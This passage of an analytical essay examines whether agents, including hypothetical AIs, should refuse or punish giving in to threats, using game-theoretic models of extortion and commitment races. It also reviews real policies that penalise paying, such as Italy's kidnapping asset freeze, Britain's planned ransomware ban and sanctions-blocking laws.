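Some participants did suggest a motive for punishing compliance. One compared giving in to paying Danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, who then came back for more. Someone who gives in to the most aggressive extorters shows that extortion works on them, which gives AIs with opposite aims a reason to threaten them too. The threat "I will hurt you if you give in to my rival" is worth making only to someone who responds to threats. On this account, being known to give in attracts compliance punishers and so makes *a* larger.

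Another participant claimed to be a compliance punisher already, having committed to oppose both utility inverters and "anyone who feeds utility inverters". The questioner replied that this would be more reassuring from a superintelligence, and asked about an infinite hierarchy of enforcers, each committed to punishing those below, in which a basilisk might occupy every even-numbered level. The participant wasn't worried, because cooperating to prevent utility inversion is a simpler and more obvious rule for strangers to converge on than any of the oddly specific reasons for practising it. If so, powerful agents would be more likely to punish compliance than refusal, and the two dangers wouldn't cancel out. But agents could agree to oppose extorters without agreeing to hurt the extorters' victims, and the simpler rule is probably to leave the victims alone.

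## Which is stable, refusing threats or obeying them?

So far, the mayor has had to estimate the chance of meeting an unconditional threatener. But crime bosses choose their policies too, and they will make threats if they gain from doing so. If each side kept adjusting to the other, only some pairs of policies would last. Yudkowsky's view that unconditional threateners have little reason to exist is more plausible if refusal would last and compliance would not.

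### Three policies for the boss

Suppose the boss can threaten every mayor, threaten none, or find out each mayor's policy and threaten only those who would comply.

| | Mayor complies | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss always threatens** | mayor −10, boss 20 | mayor −100, boss −1 |
| **Boss never threatens** | mayor 0, boss 0 | mayor 0, boss 0 |
| **Boss threatens only compliers** | mayor −10, boss 20 | mayor 0, boss 0 |

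Three of the six combinations are equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by switching policy. Two come from the original game. In one, he always threatens and she complies, and in the other, he never threatens and she refuses. In the third equilibrium, he threatens only compliers and she refuses. She would lose 10 by switching, and he would gain nothing.

If the boss threatens only compliers, he earns as much from a complier as he would by always threatening, and he saves 1 when the mayor turns out to be a refuser. Threatening only compliers therefore *weakly dominates* always threatening, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. It also weakly dominates never threatening, which earns nothing from compliers.

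An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if each party's policy is still a best response when there is a tiny chance that the other has adopted any of its other policies by mistake. Suppose 1% of the mayors who mean to comply refuse by mistake. A boss who always threatens averages 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 = 19.79, while one who threatens only compliers averages 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. He switches to threatening only compliers, and then the mayors would rather refuse. The equilibrium in which he never threatens isn't trembling-hand perfect either, because a few accidental compliers would give him a reason to look for compliers and threaten them. Only the third equilibrium, in which he threatens only compliers and the mayors refuse, is trembling-hand perfect.

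Yudkowsky had no formal model in 2012 to support his claim that the side that does nothing has the advantage. This game provides one, but the boss switches policies over a difference of only 0.01. The mistake also has to be in the mayor's policy, where the boss can see it. If she plans to comply and then forgets to do the favour, he has already threatened her and loses 1 under either policy.

A threatener may have to pay to find out a mayor's policy. If one mayor in 100 refuses threats, he will pay at most 0.01 per mayor to find out which ones do, and if half refuse, he will pay up to 0.5. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that when complicated strategies are costly, evolution in a single game favours a simple fixed action. Threatening everyone is a very simple action. But deterrence can still survive when information is costly. In *Evolution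 of deterrence with costly reputation information*, players can pay to learn whether others have recently retaliated. People who always reject unfair offers get a reputation as tough bargainers, and fair offers can prevail in the long run.

### When the target can adapt

In the table, only the boss can adapt his policy to the other player's. If he must instead threaten every mayor or none, the same test gives the opposite answer. Complying now weakly dominates refusing, because it gets the mayor −10 instead of −100 if he threatens her and makes no difference if he doesn't. If a boss who means to leave mayors alone threatens one in 1,000 by mistake, a refuser loses 0.1 on average and a complier loses 0.01. The only equilibrium that survives small mistakes is the one in which he threatens and she complies.

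Now suppose the boss and the mayor can both adapt. The boss has all three policies again, and the mayor gets a third, which is to comply with bosses who threaten everyone and refuse bosses who threaten only compliers. She gets −10 against a boss who always threatens, and a boss who threatens only compliers leaves her alone because he sees that she would refuse him. Her new policy weakly dominates both of her old ones.

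Unfortunately, it also leads the boss to always threaten, because he gets 20 from her that way and nothing if he threatens only compliers. That is now the only equilibrium that survives small mistakes, and she gets −10 in it, compared with 0 when she could only comply or refuse.

So the do-nothing advantage belongs to whoever can't respond to the other's policy, and the mayor has it only if the boss believes she won't make exceptions for people like him. Yudkowsky's ladder of higher-order blackmailers was meant to solve this problem. His answer is to refuse at every level, which amounts to giving up the third policy even though that policy looks better in every row.

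### Adding a compliance punisher

A compliance punisher can support refusal without anyone giving up an option. Suppose he inflicts a harm of 95 on any mayor whose policy is to comply, whether or not anyone has threatened her.

| | Mayor complies | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss always threatens** | mayor −105, boss 20 | mayor −100, boss −1 |
| **Boss never threatens** | mayor −95, boss 0 | mayor 0, boss 0 |
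| **Boss threatens only compliers** | mayor −105, boss 20 | mayor 0, boss 0 |

Refusing is now strictly better for the mayor in every row. If the boss always threatens, she gains 5 by refusing rather than giving in, so "always threaten" and "give in" no longer form an equilibrium. Once she refuses, he would rather stop threatening. Any harm above 90 has this effect, even when the boss can't tell one mayor from another, a case where refusing did badly before.

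The middle row also matters because, without a punisher, a mayor whom nobody threatens gets 0 under either policy and so has no reason to remain a refuser. In a town that has been quiet for years, mayors could drift into being compliers until some boss noticed that threats would work again. With a punisher, mayors who become compliers are worse off even when nobody is making threats.

A much weaker punisher is enough to stop the drift. Let *h* be the harm he does to a complier and *x* the chance that a boss threatens a mayor by mistake, whatever her policy. A complier loses 10*x* + *h* on average and a refuser loses 100*x*, so refusing is better whenever *h* is greater than 90*x*. If fewer than one mayor in 90 is threatened by mistake, a harm of 1 is enough. As before, this works only if the punisher can tell what a mayor would do before she gives in.

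The table also assumes that the punisher's policy is fixed. If he chooses it like everyone else, the old equilibrium can return. The boss threatens everyone, the mayors would comply whatever the punisher did, and the punisher doesn't attack them because doing so is a nuisance and would change nothing. None of them gains by changing policy alone. The punisher therefore needs to commit before the mayors settle on compliance, and he faces the same difficulty as a blackmailer whose victims might ignore him.

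### Thieves, victims and learning

People usually learn from experience or act on inherited feelings rather than calculate equilibria. In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) studied which of these two ways of behaving wins in a game between a thief and a victim. The thief can steal, and the victim can then retaliate, though doing so leaves the victim worse off. In the mayor's game, the boss's threat corresponds to stealing and the mayor's refusal corresponds to retaliating, because refusing hurts her more than giving in would but keeps the boss from profiting.

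A flexible player learns what works against each opponent, while a rigid one does the same thing against everyone. The model has two equilibria. In one, victims retaliate every time, and thieves learn to rob only people who don't. In the other, thieves steal every time, and victims learn that retaliating is pointless.

Which of these evolves depends on which learner usually gives in first when a flexible thief meets a flexible victim. If victims stop retaliating before thieves stop stealing, learning gets victims robbed, so natural selection favours victims who retaliate no matter what, and thieves do best by staying flexible. If thieves back down first, selection favours thieves who keep stealing despite retaliation. As Morris and colleagues argue, flexibility is useful against a variety of opponents but risky, because an opponent can teach a learner to give in.

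A mayor who learned from experience would almost certainly back down before the boss did, because each time she refuses, she loses 90 more than if she had complied, while he loses only 1 more than if he had left her alone. She therefore has a lot to gain from being unable to learn. But if he needs five refusals before he stops, she first loses 500, which is worth it only if he would otherwise have threatened her more than 50 times.

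Some evidence supports rigid retaliation. In *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014) simulated agents that learned by Q-learning, repeatedly updating their estimates of how much reward each action brings. The agents reproduced according to the rewards they actually earned, but they learned from a subjective sense of reward, which could evolve. They typically evolved a taste for punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to remove. They also evolved a reluctance to steal, but it was weak enough that they soon learned to rob anyone who didn't punish them. Human participants in an experiment behaved similarly.

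This favors refusers only if refusing is the last move. In the mayor's story, the boss still has to decide whether to publish after the mayor refuses. A boss who always publishes after a refusal is also a resolute punisher, and a mayor who learns to give in to him is as flexible as the thieves. The experiments support being rigid, but they provide little evidence about whether threateners or targets will manage it.

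A whole population of rigid refusers may not last either. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that a commitment to punish matters only if opportunists adapt to it, and that opportunism is an advantage only if people differ in how committed they are. If every mayor refused, a boss would gain nothing from being able to tell which mayors would give in, and bosses might lose that ability if maintaining it took any resources. Some mixture of types seems more likely than universal refusal.

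### Threats against making threats

New British prime ministers write secret letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation may deter a strike, even though retaliation would be pointless by the time anyone opened the letter. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, imagine that an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation, the prime minister's only way to deter a strike, would then cause one.

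The enemy has threatened Britain for making a threat, which works because the enemy committed first. A prime minister who committed first could announce that Britain would forbid retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would otherwise attack them straight away. The enemies would then do best to comply.

The boss can use the same trick. On election night, he could bind himself to publish the mayor's secrets if she ever visits a hypnotist, or to burn down the house of anyone who offers to punish compliance. Her best option is then to avoid hypnotists and pay him.

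In Landis and Schwartzbach's model, a commitment is a program that nobody can alter and that can depend on the other parties' commitments. The first to commit can force a follower to accept an outcome if another possible outcome is even worse for the follower. In one of their examples, one player has a coin and the other can start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Normally the player with the coin keeps it, because nobody would start the war over it. But if the other player first commits to starting the war unless he gets the coin, the player with the coin hands it over.

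The mayor and the boss can each do this to the other. He can make her accept −10 because −100 would be worse for her, and she can make him accept 0 because −1 would be worse for him. As long as both commitments are absolute, the outcome depends only on who commits first, even though she has far more to lose.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibria stay the same when the players can make such commitments, in any order. The mayor's game isn't resilient. They also prove that if one party has a commitment that would change the outcome, giving someone else the chance to commit last can't undo it. A mayor who goes to the hypnotist after the boss has bound himself is too late for the same reason.

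These commitments already exist as smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain and that their creators can no longer control. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until the sale is complete. In one, a seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived and lose a deposit. The other scheme does the same job but resists such attacks. So designers can sometimes remove the advantage of committing first, but checking whether they have succeeded is computationally intractable in general.

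### Programs that read each other

The answer changes if nobody goes first and each party's commitment can depend on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proposal, made by Kalai and co-authors in 2010. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player commits to cooperate if the other has made the same commitment. Neither can then gain by defecting, because the other would no longer cooperate. In a closely related idea, which computer scientists call "program equilibrium", each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts.

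But this makes too many outcomes stable. Folk theorems show that conditional commitments can support almost any outcome that gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The mayor can guarantee herself −10 by complying with everything, and the boss can guarantee himself 0 by never threatening anyone.

Suppose they submit programs that toss a coin together. On heads, he makes his threat and she does the favours. On tails, he leaves her alone. On average she gets −5 and he gets 10. If his program finds that hers isn't the expected one, it threatens her. If hers finds that his isn't the expected one, it refuses. By submitting a different program, she would get at best −10 and he would get at best 0, so neither gains by switching.

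Similar programs could have her pay every time, or never. They could even include some pointless destruction. If he publishes her secrets 5% of the time, she pays 20% of the time, and nothing happens the rest of the time, she averages −7 and he averages 3.95. Each would still do worse by submitting a different program.

People might all become compliance punishers, attacking anyone who would give in to a threat and anyone who fails to join the attack. They might equally do this to people who refuse. Either custom would be stable once established, because anyone who departed from it alone would suffer. This gives Yudkowsky's comparison some support as a claim about what is possible, but a mayor still has to find out which custom her town has.

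The programs also have to recognise each other. A program can check whether the other's text matches an agreed text, but then two programs that would behave identically can treat each other as enemies because their texts differ. Zhu and colleagues note that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical and can make their commitments incompatible.

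Their own scheme avoids this. Each agent proposes an action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds them only if everyone agrees; otherwise they all act as they like. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would be useless to the boss. The mayor wouldn't agree to a plan in which she pays him, and without her agreement he would be free to keep quiet, as he would prefer to do once she refused. A society that enforced agreements but not one-sided vows would keep most of the benefits of commitment and make extortion harder.

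### Commitment races

If whoever commits first gets their way, everyone has a reason to commit quickly. This is the worry behind Kokotajlo's commitment races. "First" here means before learning of the others' commitments, so an agent can lose by thinking too much. If the mayor works out that the boss has already committed, she will comply, so she would have done better to commit before thinking about him.

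*The Commitment Races problem* compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both do better if they wait, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, everyone would gain from learning more before committing, but each agent gains from committing a little sooner than the others. Kokotajlo thought AIs might be especially prone to this because they could bind themselves by changing their own code. People find it harder to bind themselves, which is sometimes fortunate. For example, a friend of his used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy.

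One commenter objected that a commitment is useless if the other party doesn't know about it. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. But the other driver can avoid seeing this by wearing a blindfold, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo agreed that this made things messier, but replied that each driver's best choice still depends on what they expect the other to do, and that they can still crash if they guess wrong.

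Yudkowsky invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He recommended the same doubt about stories in which two agents have $10 to divide and whoever commits first gets $9. He found it especially suspicious that the agent with less computing power would win. In his view, a sensible agent would respond to greedy demands so that making them early gained nothing, for instance by accepting them only some of the time.

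Another commenter pointed out that an opponent could do the same to him, by checking what he regards as fair and punishing him more the further this was from the opponent's own idea of fairness. This would give him a reason to change his standards, just as he had hoped to give the opponent one. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to play along, however sophisticated the opponent was. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky would also be worse off, because he would lose the $1 he could have had.

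That exchange closely resembles the dispute over the mayor. Each side has a policy of punishing the other's policy, and each policy works well if the other side adapts, but neither argument shows which side should adapt.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone knew a general solution. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and wasn't sure a solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even informally. Dai thought it plausible that everyone would just try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or that there would be a messy mixture of racing and trading.

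Yudkowsky then agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties he thought a solution needed, not claiming he could derive one from first principles. This makes his denial much weaker than it first sounds. He has a good reason to hope that rational agents could avoid commitment races, but no procedure that would tell the mayor what to do.

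### A solution that its author partly withdrew

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed such a procedure for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The post argued that there is no real hurry, because an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can delay looking as long as it likes. Both sides should therefore think carefully, commit to something reasonable, and only then look.

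The post illustrates this with a pie. Each side commits in advance to the share it will take. If the shares add up to more than the whole pie, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what was left for them. It then destroys another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of its demand.

If both demand 51%, they end up with 47% each. More generally, if both demand *d*%, the share *x* that each keeps satisfies

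*x* = (100 − *d*) − ½(*d* − *x*)

so *x* = 200 − 3*d*. Each extra point they both demand above 50 costs each of them three. Demands of 51% waste only 6% of the pie, but demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and demands of two-thirds leave them with nothing. The scheme works if the two sides guess each other's demands well, which the post expects superintelligent agents to do.

The extra half-point is meant to deter greed. Suppose one side demands 70% and the other 51%. Without the extra destruction, the greedy side would keep 49%, the same as if it had asked for 49%, so it would lose nothing by demanding more. With it, the greedy side gets 28% and the other gets 9%. Like a compliance punisher, the scheme incurs some losses now to remove a reason for making excessive demands.

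On 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. He worried that an agent might accidentally imagine another accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. Three days later, he reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who had become as unyielding as a rock *before* realising that the agent would make this exception. The exception helps when the agent meets such a rock, and it doesn't seem to encourage others to become rocks, since it excludes anyone who was counting on it. But if agents make this exception, someone can win by becoming a rock without knowing that this will work.

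The mayor's third policy had the same defect. She could pay bosses who threaten everyone and tell herself that her policy hadn't influenced them to do so. Each payment would look sensible, but the bosses who had blindly committed themselves to making threats would still profit.

A commenter on the post had suggested a way to resist this. When someone refuses a rock's demand, the refusal is aimed at whoever decided to become the rock. If unfair bargainers often disguise themselves as rocks, people will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, which removes the benefit of the disguise. The author thought this might be a better account than his own, but it requires the bargainer's earlier decision to depend somehow on how others would later respond. He suggested that even a simple mind might imagine parts of a more complex mind's reasoning and so be influenced by it. He had become less certain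 that commitment races end fairly, and claimed only that his scheme might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

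## What has happened where giving in is punished in practice?

Some governments already penalise people who pay ransoms, or firms that obey another country's sanctions or boycotts. Unlike Yudkowsky's attackers, these governments mostly wait until someone has given in, because a court can't see what a person would have done.

### Italy's freeze on families' money

Gangs in Italy kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom in the 1970s and 1980s. Some magistrates responded by freezing the assets of victims' relatives, and in 1991 Italy made this compulsory. The law required judges to freeze the assets of the victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives living with them. Judges could also freeze other people's assets if they had good reason to think the money would go towards a ransom (*Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8*, 1991, as published by Italy's highest court, the Corte Suprema di Cassazione).

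Close relatives who found a way to pay anyway faced no punishment, but friends and go-betweens who helped them did. For the family, the law worked mainly by taking away the means of paying. It offered them no compensation, though a judge could release money for family or business needs. Prosecutors could also arrange a ransom payment under police control to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers.

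The rule on insurance came closest to punishing a disposition, because it applied to people who had only prepared to comply. An Italian who bought insurance against having to pay a ransom in Italy risked one to three years in prison, even if nobody was ever kidnapped.

A 1998 bill in the Senato della Repubblica, Italy's upper house, cited the numbers as evidence that the law had deterred kidnappers. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, give reason to doubt this. They combined police records with published accounts and counted 688 kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. Gangs carried out 511 of them from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, but only about ten a year over the next decade. Most of the fall therefore came before the law passed in 1991, and kidnappings continued afterward.

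The fall has several other possible explanations. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia behind most of the kidnappings, was moving into the cocaine trade, which paid better and carried less risk. Police forces that had competed with each other began to coordinate. At Luino in 1990, armed officers killed four gang members before they could carry out a planned abduction. Kidnappers could also no longer get early release unless they cooperated with investigators. Barbieri and Mete give most weight to political pressure on a weak government embarrassed by television coverage of victims' families. The law applied to the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare regions with and without it.

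Barbieri and Mete also think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991 despite the freeze, and that officials secretly stayed in contact with the gangs while announcing that such contact was forbidden. In a 1998 debate in the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, a speaker accused the state of freezing families' assets while bargaining with criminals itself. If this was true, kidnappers could still hope to get money from the government when they knew a family couldn't pay.

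### How the freeze affected captivity

The freeze may change how long a kidnapper holds out once he has a hostage. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) models him as choosing each day between taking the family's current offer and waiting for a better one. Waiting raises the offer, but the police may find him or the hostage may escape or die.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that he loses everything, and ignore his other costs. If the offer is *R* and rises by *z* a day, he accepts once *R* is at least 0.95(*R* + *z*), which happens when *R* reaches 19*z*.

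| | First offer | Daily rise | Days he waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Freeze makes it harder to raise more later | 100 | 6 | 3 |
| Freeze also blocks most of the money at hand | 40 | 6 | 13 |

The freeze can therefore shorten a kidnapping or lengthen it. Detotto and colleagues studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victims survived. In their first analysis, the law had no detectable effect on how long people were held. But kidnappings had been getting longer for decades, and when the researchers adjusted for this trend, a hostage taken after the law was about three times as likely to be freed on any given day.

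After 1991, the kidnappings seem to fall into two groups. Some ended within days, perhaps because the kidnappers wanted the money before a judge could freeze it, while others lasted around 200 days. Detotto and colleagues report that the law made kidnappings of four days or fewer significantly more common. But the effect they print is practically zero, with a standard error about seventy times larger, so this result deserves little weight. Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings came after the law, which makes any estimate unreliable.

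The study also can't show how many kidnappings the law prevented, because it includes only people who were kidnapped. It leaves out 28 cases in which the victim died, so it can't show whether the freeze made kidnappings deadlier. In their encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping*, Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warn that it may affect deaths and the length of captivity.

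### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

The case for punishing payment depends on payment encouraging more threats. A kidnapping in Italy shows that this can happen even with a single victim. Cesare Casella's kidnappers demanded eight billion lire, then settled for one billion, which his family paid in August 1988. Barbieri and Mete recount that the kidnappers then called this a first instalment and demanded two billion more. Casella was held until he escaped in January 1990.

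In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) studied kidnappings by terrorists in many countries, which they divided into three groups by how often the countries made concessions. Their model allows the average rate of kidnappings to jump at dates estimated from the data. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. Detotto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Brandt and Sandler that each concession leads to two or three more abductions.

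These estimates support the idea that giving in harms other people, but they don't come from an experiment. A well-organised group may be good at both winning concessions and kidnapping people, so concessions and kidnappings can rise together even if the concessions aren't the main cause. Even if paying does lead to more kidnappings, a ban on paying might not prevent them, because people may pay anyway.

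*Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, questions how much money motivates terrorist kidnappers. Most begin with political demands, such as the release of prisoners, and ask for a ransom later as a "Plan B". Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before making any ransom demands. It then reportedly asked for €100 million for one of them, the journalist James Foley, a sum so large that the group may not have been very interested in being paid. A ban on ransoms would do little to deter kidnappers like these. But releasing prisoners is also a concession, so this objection is stronger against bans on paying money than against refusing concessions in general.

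*To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) had already questioned pledges never to negotiate. Such a pledge deters hostage-takers only if they believe it and gain nothing when negotiations fail. The government must also keep it even when a hostage's death would be worse for the government than breaking its word. A government can sincerely plan to refuse and still give in once someone has kidnapped a busload of schoolchildren.

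The pledge is easy to undermine. A kidnapper with the crime boss's payoffs still profits if the government gives in for only one hostage in 20. If he loses 1 from a refusal but gains 2 from the publicity it brings, he gains 1 overall even when the government never gives in.

A penalty for paying could make the pledge easier to believe, because officials would lose something by breaking it. But a government usually decides whether to enforce its own laws. This may be why Italy found it easier to freeze a family's bank account than to stop secret dealings by the state.

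### Britain's planned ban on ransomware payments

Britain is preparing to punish payment more directly. In the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), ministers announced plans on 3 December to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs. They intend to include the ban in the National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that they gave no timetable and didn't explain how they would enforce it.

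According to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, organisations that broke the ban could face fines or other sanctions. Other businesses could still pay, though medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment. The government considers a ban on all private companies disproportionate. It has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend against and respond to attacks, but has announced no fund to compensate a hospital that refuses to pay and loses its records.

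Whether the ban protects hospitals depends on whether attackers choose their victims. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop in early 2025 at RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, with 38 participants from industry, government and law enforcement. Some doubted the ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunists who don't target Britain in particular. They also thought British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world total.

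Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 organisations, 300 of them pay, and each payment leaves the gang $290 before fixed costs of $29,000. The gang makes a profit of $58,000. If 50 of the victims are British and 30% of them would normally pay, a ban that stops every British victim from paying costs the gang 15 payments, or $4,350. The gang still makes $53,650 and has no reason to check where its victims are before it attacks. The number of attacks stays the same, and the British victims who would have paid lose their files.

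The ban would do more to deter attackers who pick their targets. A gang that knows hospitals can't pay may leave them alone, but it may then attack private companies that can. That would help the hospitals without reducing the total number of attacks. According to Eastern Eye, the cybersecurity consultant Jen Ellis told the BBC that a ban might encourage organisations to become more resilient but would have to be much broader to stop criminals.

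The government replies that criminals have less reason to attack when they can't expect to be paid. This reasoning is sound for gangs that can tell which organisations the ban covers. But many public bodies already had policies against paying, according to an executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, so the ban may change fewer decisions than its scope suggests. It would mainly turn a policy that managers could abandon in an emergency into one they could be punished for abandoning.

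Ransomware payments worldwide fell for the second year running in 2025, to around $820 million, according to figures from Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, reported by Help Net Security. Fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest share on record. If payments keep falling after Britain's ban takes effect, supporters may credit the ban with a decline that had already begun, as happened with Italy's law.

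### Firms caught between two governments

When a government threatens to punish foreign firms for trading with its enemies, the firms' own governments sometimes threaten to punish them for obeying. The European Union's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids European firms from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Member states set the penalties. In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring sanctions, the EU updated the statute to cover them.

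Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, then cancelled its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was on the American sanctions list. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States. German law allowed a fine of up to €500,000 for breaking the blocking statute. The bank sued, arguing the cancellation was illegal.

Suppose a firm that keeps an Iranian customer has a 10% chance of losing American business worth €100 million. Suppose also that if it drops the customer without giving a reason, the authorities have a 20% chance of proving why.

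| What the firm does | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps the customer | €10 million |
| Drops the customer and admits the reason | €500,000 |
| Drops the customer and gives no reason | €100,000 |

The firm's best choice is to comply quietly. If the authorities were certain to prove why it dropped the customer, the fine would have to exceed €10 million to make the firm keep the customer. With only a one in five chance of proof, the fine would have to exceed €50 million. A firm can also avoid the fine by never taking Iranian customers.

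In December 2021, in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, the EU's Court of Justice made it riskier for firms to comply quietly with American sanctions. It held that the statute applies even if no American authority has ordered the firm to comply. A firm may normally cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it did so to comply with the sanctions, the firm has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can annul the cancellation, and the firm must keep serving the customer. Annulment could matter much more to the firm than the fine, because the firm loses what it hoped to gain by complying.

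The court therefore considered the reason for an act as well as the act itself. A telephone company can drop a bank for not paying its bills, but not because the United States has blacklisted it. The Finnish doctor who made the decision that relatives were demanding, but did so on medical grounds, would have a defence under a rule like this, although he might have trouble proving it.

European firms' behaviour from 2018 on suggests that the statute did little to make them refuse. In 2018 the oil company Total said it would leave a large Iranian gas project unless it got an American exemption, because American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Maersk, Siemens and Peugeot's owner also cut back or stopped their business in Iran. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks that November, citing the stability of the global financial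 system rather than the sanctions. Its statement shows how a firm can do what a threat demands without admitting it is giving in.

The EU's imports from Iran, mostly oil, fell by more than 90% between 2017 and 2019. The fall doesn't measure how many firms would have complied by choice, because even a firm that wanted to keep trading needed banks, insurers and ships. Some European governments set up INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran that avoided American banks, but it completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The statute also lets firms sue whoever caused their losses to recover them, but this is of little use against a foreign government, which can usually claim immunity. In September 2025, the EU restored its own sanctions on Iran, which gave European firms a lawful reason to drop many Iranian customers.

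The country that made the threat has sometimes given way. In 1998, the United States waived sanctions on Total's investment in Iran as part of a wider settlement with the EU. The blocking statute may not have been the reason, because the EU had also challenged American sanctions at the World Trade Organization in 1996. In 2007, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans so that an American investor could buy it. Austria began proceedings against the bank, which then got an American exemption and restored the accounts. But in 2018, the United States rejected European requests for broad exemptions.

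### Boycotts of Israel and Chinese countersanctions

The United States has its own rules against complying with foreign pressure. Congress passed them in the 1970s because of the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The rules bar American firms from agreeing to boycott Israel and from providing information about their business there to support the boycott. Firms must also report many of the boycott requests they receive to the Commerce Department, which can fine them for violations. Firms that take part in the boycott also lose some tax benefits under separate rules.

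These rules seem to have worked better than the EU's. In *Taxed Avoidance*, the economist James Hines (1997) found that American firms were less willing to go along with the boycott when doing so would cost them more in tax. He relied on what firms reported, so he couldn't tell how many complied secretly. Some boycotting governments also stopped requiring a certificate that goods did not come from Israel and accepted one stating their country of origin, which American law allowed. Firms could then make the sale without openly joining the boycott, and customs officers could still check that the goods weren't Israeli.

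The difference probably depends on which side can harm the firm more. An American exporter had much more to lose at home than in any one boycotting country, and the boycotting governments wanted American goods. A European multinational faced a modest fine at home but could lose access to American banks.

China uses similar methods. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Targets of the sanctions who are harmed by such compliance can sue for compensation. This compensation does not go to firms that suffer for refusing to comply, but separate rules issued by the Commerce Ministry in January 2021 allow the government to support firms that lose heavily by obeying an order not to comply. The same government can therefore both punish compliance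 and reward refusal.

Clothing companies have come under pressure from both America and China. American law presumes that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars their import unless the importer can prove otherwise. In 2024, China's Commerce Ministry began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, for allegedly boycotting Xinjiang cotton. It put PVH on its "unreliable entity" list in February 2025, under yet another set of rules. A company can try to run separate supply chains, keeping Xinjiang cotton out of clothes for America but allowing it in clothes for China. That could satisfy both governments if each cares only about what crosses its own borders, but China may still see a firm that refuses to use the cotton anywhere as giving in to Washington.

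### The objection from duress

All these laws can hurt people who are already being threatened. In *Abrogazione dell'articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, the Italian senator Martelli (1997) proposed repealing the asset freeze for this reason. He argued that the freeze had left families unable to free their relatives and had made captivity longer and more painful. He also objected to penalising people who, out of solidarity, helped a family raise money.

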